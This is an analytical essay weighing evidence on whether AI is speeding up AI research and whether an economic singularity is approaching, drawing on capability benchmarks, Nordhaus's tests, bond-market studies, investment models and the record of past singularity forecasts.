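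Strassen's method is more practical, but applying it once removes only an eighth of the multiplications. It also requires more additions, moves more data and can introduce larger rounding errors. AI chips, moreover, have circuits built for the ordinary method. A better theoretical bound therefore doesn't necessarily make training faster.

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, a mathematical advance with no obvious effect on training. It also found a better way to divide ordinary matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. This made one important operation 23 per cent faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent.

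### Time horizons

METR's time horizons cover a wider range of tasks, mostly in software. METR measures how long skilled people take on each task and has the models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $P$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ is how long the task takes a person, and $b$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the value of $t$ at which the chance of success is one half.

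| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Two months later, METR issued a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Before the correction, METR calculated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. Anthropic more recently estimated that they double roughly every four months.

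METR has run out of sufficiently long tasks. To find a model's time horizon, it needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. If the model completes most of the longest ones, METR can't tell whether the model's horizon is 20 hours or 200. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It therefore can't tell from its measurements whether progress accelerated after early 2026, when AI was taking over much more of the research.

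A longer time horizon also doesn't necessarily mean faster research. A model fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, and someone has to check its work to find the failures. Code that passes an automated test may still need a lot of work before an engineer would accept it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index has not run out of hard tests in the same way, because Epoch can add harder ones. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and dates the acceleration to April 2024. It also finds a smaller acceleration, of 40 per cent, in METR's time horizons, which it dates to October 2024.

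AI research assistants are unlikely to have caused this acceleration, because it came too early. Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code at the start of 2025. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. People seem to have found a better method and used more compute on it.

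The index has so far not accelerated again, as it might have in 2025 or 2026 if AI had begun to speed up overall progress. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch's September page on Astra. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch estimates for the period since 2024. During roughly the same period, AI went from helping with Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it.

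The steady slope has at least two possible explanations. AI may have added little to the overall pace, or it may have added a lot while further progress became harder by about the same amount. The index cannot distinguish them because it doesn't show how fast the companies would have advanced without AI. Models also take months to develop, so any recent acceleration of research might not have affected the scores yet.

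Mythos Preview briefly looked like the start of a second acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's own version of the index, on which Claude models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year until Mythos Preview. Growth rose to 28.8 points a year if the trend changed at Opus 4.5, or to 67.4 if it changed at Opus 4.6. The estimate more than doubles when the starting point moves by one model, so it is too sensitive to that choice to show a lasting change.

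There were also ordinary explanations for the jump. Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new class of larger models, so Anthropic may have used more compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* adds that Anthropic may have optimised the model more heavily for the tests it uses internally. Naam found a smaller jump when he rescaled the scores to match public ones, though his graph may contain errors. Mythos Preview scored about 161 in April. If the best score had kept growing at 67 points a year, it would have been close to 190 by September, but Epoch measured 167 for Astra. That gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the two versions of the index use different tests.

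### The overall pace

Anthropic has tried to estimate AI's effect on the pace of its overall progress and has not found a sustained doubling that it can attribute to AI. After measuring how much Mythos Preview helped its staff, it wrote that doubling the pace would require a gain "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean staff working about 40 times as fast, and argues that about 5 times would be enough.

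To see how much this disagreement matters, suppose that progress speeds up by a constant power $a$ of the speed-up in staff work:

$$\text{speed-up of progress} = (\text{speed-up of staff work})^{a}$$

If doubling the pace of progress takes a 40-fold speed-up of staff work, $a$ is about 0.19, and if it takes a fivefold speed-up, $a$ is about 0.43. A real fourfold gain would then make overall progress 30 per cent faster in the first case and 80 per cent faster in the second. Both are less than a doubling, but an 80 per cent acceleration should show up in the index before long. The staff's estimate may also have been too high, which would make both percentages too high.

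METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is based on access to the company's internal evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is believable, but the redactions prevent other researchers from checking the assessment. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it, so the overall speed-up is hard to determine even for people who can see the data.

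### What the 22 researchers concluded

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published on 28 September, concludes that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. It also says governments should take seriously the possibility that companies will fully automate AI research within a few years. Its 22 authors include modern AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

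Much of their case depends on what would happen after full automation. They cite estimates of the returns to research in three areas of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Progress would accelerate at any value above 1. They calculate that each doubling of training efficiency would take 76 per cent as long as the one before, using the average of these estimates and assuming that better software currently doubles efficiency every 4.5 months. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

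The three estimates are much more uncertain than that calculation suggests. Their 90 per cent intervals run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so progress might fade instead in two of the three areas. The true returns could be lower if past improvements depended on growing compute, or higher because most estimates leave out improvements made after the main stage of training.

The researchers also call the evidence mixed on whether a shortage of compute for experiments would limit the loop, and say they have no direct evidence on how much training time would matter.

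The paper shows that prominent researchers inside and outside the companies consider an intelligence explosion a serious possibility. But it reviews existing evidence, so it should not count as a separate measurement. Its figures for AI's share of code and research come from Anthropic. It cites *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* for its judgement that the threshold is near. The calculation in that paper used the same Anthropic staff survey and a very uncertain estimate of the returns to research.

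## What the economy and financial markets show

Most measurements of AI's effect on research come from the companies that sell AI. National accounts and bond prices are public, and nobody compiles them to promote AI, so they are the natural place to look for an economic singularity. Nordhaus worked out which signs should appear before one.

### Why cheap computing might speed up growth

The cost of a standard calculation has fallen by about half every year since 1940. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, points out that this does not by itself determine economic growth, because an economy also needs food, energy and labour. If those stay scarce, better computers eventually stop mattering. Their effect on growth depends on how easily computing can substitute for other goods and inputs (the elasticity of substitution).

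His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital". Output grows at the rate

$$g_Y = \alpha\,(g_A + g_K) + (1-\alpha)\,g_L$$

where $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, $g_A$ is how fast capital improves, $g_K$ is how fast its quantity grows, and $g_L$ is the growth of the workforce. Suppose the workforce is constant and effective capital, $g_A + g_K$, grows 10 per cent a year. If capital's share is 40 per cent, output grows 4 per cent a year. If the share is 80 per cent, output grows 8 per cent.

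If the elasticity is above 1, businesses keep replacing labour with cheaper computing, and $\alpha$ rises towards 100 per cent. If it is below 1, both $\alpha$ and growth in output per person fall towards zero. If it is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate.

An elasticity above 1 has a second effect, because the extra output pays for more computers. Once capital earns nearly all income, growth approaches

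$$g_Y = h + s\,c\,e^{ht}$$

where $h$ is the annual improvement in computing, $s$ is the share of output that people invest, and $c$ is a constant. This is the "double" exponential growth that Kurzweil described. It has no date at which output becomes infinite, so Nordhaus had to choose a threshold, and he put the singularity at the point where growth passes 20 per cent a year. In his example, with computing improving 10 per cent a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth took about 70 years to go off the chart. Wages also soared, even though workers' share of income shrank towards nothing.

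### Nordhaus's tests

The 2015 paper has seven tests, one of what people buy and six of how the economy produces it. Five were negative and two were positive.

| Expected before a singularity | American data | Verdict in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | Shifted slightly away from them, 1929–2012 | Negative |
| Productivity growth rises | Averaged 1.3% a year, 1949–2014, with a slight decline | Negative |
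| Capital's share of income rises | Rose almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% | Negative |
| Capital grows faster than output | Grew slightly more slowly than output from 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Software rose from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012 | Positive |
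| Wages grow faster | Grew 2.0% a year in the 1990s, then 1.1% | Negative |

Even the positive results implied a long wait. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. If the share kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach that level in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. Nordhaus called this kind of projection "clearly a primitive exercise". Extending the trend in a straight line probably exaggerates the wait, because the theory being tested predicts acceleration. But some of the rise in capital's share may come from housing or measurement errors rather than computers.

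The published article, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), has six tests, according to *Tracking the economic singularity*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page that follows them. Four are the same as in 2015, including the two that had come out positive. Wages, the price of capital goods and consumer spending are no longer on the list. Leaving out spending makes sense, because a shift in what people buy can raise overall growth no higher than the growth rate of the fastest-improving industry. The conclusion did not change. In the article's opening, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), Nordhaus "tentatively" finds no singularity near but says the tests could give early warning of one.

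One of the two additions is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. It matters more than anything else in the theory, but estimates for the whole economy are so close to 1 that economists can't tell whether the true value is above or below it.

The other addition is productivity growth that official statistics miss. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued that apps and devices were causing a productivity boom that nobody knew how to measure. According to *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from the American think tank FAI, Kurzweil similarly points out that a smartphone adds only a few hundred dollars to measured output, though it is vastly more powerful than a computer that cost $3.1 million in 1963.

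Nordhaus replied in 2015 that businesses bought 77 per cent of information technology, and that their gains do show up in the statistics. If free internet services help an airline fill its planes, the airline's measured productivity rises. Consumers' purchases came to about 2.5 per cent of GDP. He calculated that if statisticians missed improvements of 10 per cent a year in those products, they would understate productivity growth by 0.025 percentage points a year. But 10 per cent of 2.5 per cent is 0.25, which is not trivial next to average growth of 1.3 per cent. His conclusion probably still holds, because he considered 10 per cent an upper bound, and a steady error of 0.25 points could not hide growth rising towards 20 per cent.

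### Stanford's tracker

Stanford's page tracks three of Nordhaus's six tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It omits the elasticity and unmeasured productivity because they are hard to track regularly. It also omits the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear which way that ratio should move. The ratio could rise if companies build a lot of capital before it produces much, but it would fall in a fully automated economy as each unit of capital produced more and more.

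The lab adds measures such as interest rates and energy use, for a total of twelve series. For each one, it fits a trend to data up to 2019, typically starting in 1997. It then simulates what the later values would look like if the series had stayed at its 2010 level, with the usual random variation. If the actual average over the past year is higher than 80 per cent of the simulations, the lab calls it "mild" evidence of transformation, and if it is higher than 95 per cent, "strong". These were the ratings on 1 July 2026:

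| Series | Direction | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Near its historical average | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | No break | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | No break | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Elevated | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Rising on its old trend | Strong |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, electronics | Flat or slightly down | Neutral |
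| Capital's share along the supply chain, highest of any industry | Flat, below an earlier peak | Neutral |
| Computing and similar equipment, share of business equipment | Back to its early-2000s level | Mild |
| Software, share of software and research capital | Rising since the pandemic | Mild |
| Software and research, share of business capital | Rising on its old trend | Strong |
| Growth in energy use | Near its historical average | Neutral |
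| Growth in electricity generation | Slightly up | Mild |

The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Six of the twelve series are rated mild or strong, and none points the other way. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the series were independent, two or three would get those ratings by chance. But several of the series measure overlapping things, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks.

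The two strong ratings are also weaker evidence than their label suggests. The lab compares each series with its 2010 level, so a series that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually count as strong evidence. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research were both rising long before modern AI. Nordhaus's model requires these trends to persist, but their persistence doesn't show that AI has accelerated them.

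The supply-chain measures are more specific to automation. They measure the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to the owners of capital instead of to workers, counting suppliers at every stage. A share of 100 per cent would mean that machines were making more machines with no paid labour. A hardware version of Good's loop would presumably appear first in the electronics industry, where capital's share is not rising.

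The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has recently changed only its rating of real interest rates, which an earlier edition of its page listed as neutral. The other eleven series had the same ratings in that edition as in July.

### Growth from using AI and growth from building it

The lab's test has so far found no jump in total factor productivity for economists to attribute to AI. This measure is the output growth that extra workers and equipment cannot explain, so a better way of producing things should show up in it. Because the lab averages over a year, its test would miss a surge that had only just begun.

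AI already contributes to GDP through the building of data centres. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Wachter and Wachter (2026), cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of America's 2.2 per cent growth in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, or about 0.4 percentage points. Without AI, businesses' investment in equipment would have fallen. But building a data centre adds to GDP even if nothing useful ever runs there, so this contribution reflects how much companies are spending and is weak evidence of what AI can do.

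Economists disagree widely about how much growth will come from using AI. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 per cent over ten years, which would be far too small to see in annual data. He started from the tasks that AI could do and how much money it would save on them. Wachter and Wachter instead work backwards from investment and get a much larger estimate.

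GDP will also be a poor guide in the early stages. FAI fitted a textbook model to quarterly American growth since late 2020 and calculated the range that should contain 99 per cent of future quarters. One quarter of 5 per cent annualised growth in 2027, roughly what an OpenAI employee had forecast, would fall within that range and prove little. A quarter of 10 per cent, as Elon Musk's forecast implies, would fall well outside it. The range may be too wide, because the data include the rebound from the pandemic. A full year above 5 per cent would be more informative than a single quarter, because the United States has not had one since 1984, apart from 2021.

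### Why interest rates should rise

Financial markets could react much earlier than output, because investors trade on what they expect. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now and some reason to borrow. If most people feel that way, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract savings. Expecting a catastrophe has the same effect, since there is no point in saving for a future you won't live to see. A simple version of the standard formula is

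$$r = \rho + p + \gamma g - u$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate (after inflation), $\rho$ is ordinary impatience, and $p$ is the yearly chance that money stops mattering, because everyone is dead or everything is free. Expected consumption growth is $g$, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The last term, $u$, is uncertainty, which lowers interest rates because worried people save more.

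If $\gamma$ is 2, expecting growth to be three percentage points higher raises the interest rate by six points, and expecting a 2 per cent yearly chance of extinction raises it by two. A high rate therefore doesn't show whether investors expect faster growth or extinction. The link between growth and interest rates is also less reliable than the formula suggests. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, mention a recent comparison of countries that finds the link, and earlier studies that found a weak or even negative relationship.

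### Bond yields around new models

Andrews and Farboodi (latest version July 2026) tested whether news about AI moves these rates. They took the 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and measured how yields on American government bonds changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after. They chose government bonds because their payments do not depend on the profits of AI companies.

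Long-term yields fell around the releases of new AI models, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors saw the models as a sign of coming riches or catastrophe. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields changed less around the other 13, and those changes were not statistically significant.

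Bond yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates and checked how often yields changed as much around those dates as around the releases. Measured over 15 trading days on each side, and corrected for the number of bonds tested, the $p$-value was 0.04, which is significant by the usual standard. Over 30 days it was 0.13, which is not. A second method, which shifts the yields in time relative to the releases, gave 0.08 and 0.15 for the same two windows. Sixteen of the releases were in 2025, so with the longer window nearly every trading day that year was close to a release, leaving few ordinary days for comparison.

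The simplest model gives an odd interpretation. It implies that a typical release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or made an extreme outcome such as extinction about 0.1 points less likely each year. It is hard to see why faster AI progress would do either. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations:

- The gains may go mainly to people who own shares, while the households whose saving determines bond yields expect to be worse off.
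- Rich people save more of their income, so if AI makes them richer, they buy more bonds and push yields down.
- Faster growth would improve the government's finances, which would make its bonds safer.

The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study is reasonable evidence that investors think AI matters for the whole economy, but it is not evidence that they expect a singularity. If anything, the direction of the change counts against the simplest version of that idea.

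### What the investment implies

Wachter and Wachter infer companies' expectations from what they build. They assume that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle want to make money, and that the last dollar each invests just breaks even. Then they ask how productive AI would have to become to justify the spending.

In their model, the capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity. If productivity jumps, the company has too little capital and investment surges. For the model to match the investment they project for 2027, AI companies' productivity has to rise by a factor of about 2.7. That alone would add about 5 per cent to American GDP by 2030, or a little over 1 per cent a year.

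They then allow for a further jump of the same size in each of two years, each with a 50 per cent chance. There is a one in four chance that both happen, which would raise productivity to about 20 times its original level. The paper calls its most extreme scenario "singularity". Its abstract puts the extra growth by 2030 at up to 58 percentage points, but the introduction gives about 40 for this scenario. Even 58 points over four years averages about 12 per cent a year, below Nordhaus's threshold of 20 per cent.

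This method has the advantage of using spending instead of opinions, but it assumes that the companies are right. The five firms' investment is set to reach 2.4 per cent of American GDP in 2026. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 per cent in the late 1990s, and much of it lost money. Competition may also push companies to invest even when they expect poor returns. The 2027 figure is an estimate, because none of the five had published a forecast for that year.

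The paper also helps explain why interest rates are not higher. In its calculations, expected long-run growth rises to about 7 per cent a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point. Growth is so uncertain that people save as a precaution, which offsets most of the upward pressure on rates. The uncertainty instead raises the equity premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares, by about 3 percentage points. Investors could therefore expect a boom while interest rates remain moderate, as long as they are very unsure of it. However, Andrews and Farboodi found that changes in uncertainty explained little of the fall in yields around the release of new models.

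### Which signs should come first

The main objection to all these tests is that the economy reacts late. Computers spread through American offices in the 1970s and 1980s but had little visible effect on growth until the 1990s. Good's loop could start even less visibly, inside a single company. Normal growth figures therefore show that an economic singularity has not happened, but they are weak evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is near.

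Some indicators should react sooner than others. Asset prices can move as soon as investors change their minds. Investment and the share of information capital should follow as companies buy machines, and electricity use rises when they switch them on. Capital's share of income should rise as machines replace workers. Productivity and output probably respond last, once businesses have reorganised their work.

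The ratings in Stanford's tracker roughly fit the early part of this sequence. Interest rates, computing equipment, software and electricity show mild signs, while output and productivity show none. An investment boom that ends in disappointment would look the same at this stage. Computing equipment has only returned to the share of business equipment it had in the early 2000s, around the time of the dot-com crash. Productivity data from the next few years should help distinguish the two, because a boom that pays off has to make the companies that buy AI more productive.

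Waiting for that evidence could leave little time to react. Suppose, for illustration, that growth starts at 2 per cent a year and the rate doubles every two years. It passes 5 per cent after 2.6 years, which could still be an ordinary good year. After 4.6 years it passes 10 per cent, which is too high for an ordinary good year, and two years later it reaches Nordhaus's 20 per cent.

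## How singularity dates are predicted, and how well

If economic statistics give only a few years' warning of a singularity, a date worked out in advance would be valuable. People have published such dates since at least 1960. They fit curves to history, list milestones, look for S-shaped growth, ask experts or extend recent trends in AI. Several of their dates have passed or soon will, so we can check how well the methods work.

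### Curves fitted to history

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois announced that world population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 population estimates covering about 2,000 years, which lay close to the curve

$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the year. The denominator reaches zero late in 2026, so growth is hyperbolic. Von Foerster argued that crowding slows the growth of most animal populations because the animals compete, but people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can improve its own living conditions and grow faster.

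The exact day was a joke. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the calculated date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The curve itself was a serious fit to the data, and the table compares its mid-year values with population figures from Infoplease's *Total Population of the World by Decade, 1950-2050*.

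| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.04 | 7% too low |
| 1970 | 3.31 | 3.71 | 11% too low |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.45 | 10% too low |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.28 | 3% too low |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.08 | 15% too high |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.96 | 62% too high |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.79 | 3.7 times the real figure |

The World Bank series in FRED's *Population, Total for World* is within 1 per cent of these figures for 1960 and 1970.

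For three decades, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that the formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and that population fell below its predictions only around 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* shows population still ahead in 1994, but small differences in the data can easily move the crossing by a year.

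The growth rate had departed from the formula long before. In the formula, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it should have been 1.6 per cent in 1963, 2 per cent in 1977 and 3 per cent in 1994. Ortiz-Ospina (2026) reports in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* that the real rate peaked at just over 2 per cent in 1963 and has since more than halved. The growth rate therefore stopped rising three years after the paper came out, but this did not show in the total population for another thirty years. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby could still publish an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", listed in his *Papers on World Population*.

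The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, says the mistake was to turn a temporary demographic pattern into a timeless law. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) objects that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek and that he expected society to develop some control on population. That is a fair defence of von Foerster, but not of anyone who uses the same method to predict a real date.

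Even when the curve fits, the date is uncertain. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, mentions an earlier analysis that tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the year of infinite population. With slightly different exponents, all three fitted the data up to 2000 reasonably well. Yakovenko's own fit is hyperbolic only from about 1700 to 2000, and it replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. But the World Bank counted 8.06 billion in 2023, growing by about 70 million a year, so the population has probably already passed that peak.

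### From population to output

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) applied a more careful version of von Foerster's method to world output since 10,000 BCE. In Roodman's model, the growth rate is proportional to output to the power 0.55, so it rises by about 46 per cent each time output doubles. He added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, and estimated how they would change the date at which output becomes infinite.

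*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) gives 2047 as the median date for economic output to become infinite, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. It puts the probability that this never happens at about 1 in $10^{69}$. This absurd confidence depends on assuming that the model has the right form. Roodman tested that assumption by fitting the model to data up to a given year and comparing the next observation with its simulations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, while the four observations since 1990 were all low. The model therefore underestimated growth during the Industrial Revolution and has overestimated it recently.

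Without the shocks, an economy on this curve would have grown 6.5 per cent in 2019 and almost 9 per cent in 2026. The world's real output grew 3.7 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019, enough to double, and has grown more slowly since. Roodman did not treat 2047 as a literal forecast. He concluded that the world economy may be less stable than it appears from two centuries of fairly steady growth, and that it could collapse as well as explode.

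Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) plots how long the economy took to double at different times in history. The doubling times shrank along a line that pointed to zero in the early 21st century, until the trend broke around 1960. A plausible reason is that richer societies stopped having more children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* notes that when new ideas get harder to find, exponential growth needs an exponentially growing population. Growth can be faster than exponential if more output leads to more people, who then produce more ideas. AI could restore that link if companies can turn revenue into artificial researchers. The old trend could then resume, but we can't predict the date from this argument.

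Robin Hanson divided the same history into periods of exponential growth. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he estimated that the economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and was heading towards a doubling every 6.3 years under industry. By these estimates, farming sped up growth by a factor of 246 and industry by a factor of 144. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson thought the pattern "weakly" suggested that such a period might begin within a century.

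"Weakly" is the right word, because two jumps are a tiny sample. The economy also hasn't reached the industrial growth rate, since its latest doubling took 19 years. Hanson's approach is more useful for showing that growth rates have changed by factors of more than a hundred, and that nobody living through the previous period could have predicted the next one from its trend.

### Lists of milestones

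In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, against the time until the next event. The points fall close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so the gaps between events shrink towards zero as the line approaches the present. Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, objected that the choice of events produces the trend.

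A simple example shows how. Suppose that important events have always happened at the same rate, but that a historian lists an event from $t$ years ago with a probability proportional to $1/t$, because older events are less familiar. The expected number of listed events between $T$ and $10T$ years ago is then

$$\int_T^{10T} \frac{c}{t}\,dt = c \ln 10$$

where $c$ is a constant. The result is the same for every $T$. If the list has five events from 10 to 100 years ago, it will have about five from 100 to 1,000 years ago and another five from 1,000 to 10,000. The gaps shrink steadily towards the present although history never accelerated. A historian writing in 1700 would have found a singularity approaching in 1700.

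Kurzweil responded by combining fifteen lists of milestones from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. That reduces the influence of one person's taste, but all the compilers lived in roughly the same period and would share a bias towards recent events. Modis compiled his own 28 milestones and fitted them with an S-shaped curve, on which change eventually slows. Similar evidence can therefore support opposite forecasts.

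Kurzweil chose 2045 as the date of the singularity partly because he expected $1,000 to buy $10^{26}$ calculations per second by then. At Epoch AI's estimate of late-2025 prices, $1,000 buys about $9 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If price-performance keeps growing 49 per cent a year, it will reach Kurzweil's figure around 2095. If algorithms also become three times as efficient every year, and those gains count, effective computing per dollar will reach it around 2044, about half a century earlier.

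### S-curves

Someone who expects growth to slow can fit a logistic curve, which starts almost exponential, is steepest at its midpoint and then levels off. This method has also failed. In 1920 the biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the population of the United States and calculated a ceiling of about 197 million. The country passed 200 million in 1967 and kept growing.

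The difficulty is that the early part of the curve contains little information about its ceiling. Well before the midpoint, a logistic curve is approximately

$$L(t) \approx A\,e^{(t-M)/W}$$

where $A$ is the ceiling, $M$ is the midpoint and $W$ sets the pace. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by $W \ln 2$ gives the same early curve. The data can determine the ceiling only once growth has begun to bend away from an exponential.

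In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) model the history of AI as three overlapping logistic waves. They count "famous" AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and check the result against AI papers posted to a preprint server from 2008 to 2023. In their model of the current wave, the number of systems grows fastest in mid-2024 and the number of papers late that year. They expect the wave to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough, and conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

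Their data end in 2023, so the peak was still a forecast. Separate fits put the peak at about 2018 for academic systems, 2022 for collaborations and 2023 for industry. The total cannot peak later than all its parts, so either some systems belong to none of these groups or the dates are uncertain by at least a year or two.

The close fit is also weaker evidence against a singularity than it seems. The three-wave model explains 99.96 per cent of the variation in the total count. A rival formula, best known from research on financial bubbles, explains 99.95 per cent, and in its usual form it describes growth that accelerates towards a critical date. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, the two are nearly tied for the total, though the wave model does clearly better for academic systems alone. Jin and colleagues show that the counts do not follow a simple exponential, which is easier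 than ruling out the rival formula.

A more basic objection is that counts of systems and papers measure activity rather than capability. A count gives the same weight to a minor improvement and to a model that can do a researcher's job. If rising costs left only five companies able to build frontier models, the count of systems could fall while the models kept getting better. The number of papers could grow because AI had made them easier to write. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures capability more directly, have kept rising at roughly the same pace since 2024. This doesn't rule out a later plateau, but it gives no sign that capability growth peaked when growth in the counts was supposed to.

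The forecast is also hard to disprove, because if AI keeps improving rapidly after 2040, defenders of the forecast can say that a breakthrough started a fourth wave. To make the forecast testable, they would have to define "breakthrough" in advance.

### What experts predict

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined the record of expert opinion using 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. A date in that range is soon enough to sound exciting, but the predictor will not have to answer for it for years. They found little support for the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just before they expect to die.

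In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts reported that Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked the same as non-experts', came from a spreadsheet mistake. She said that Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The public data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how someone reached a prediction, and "expert authority" was one possible answer. The study therefore can't show that expertise is useless. Its sample also consists of predictions that somebody thought worth publishing or preserving, which may be bolder than what most researchers believed.

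Surveys avoid that selection by asking many people the same question, but the answers depend heavily on how it is worded. The table gives median dates, or the dates by which respondents thought the event had an even chance of happening.

| Who answered | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | One system passes a Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
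| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test and hard question and coding tests, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
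| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

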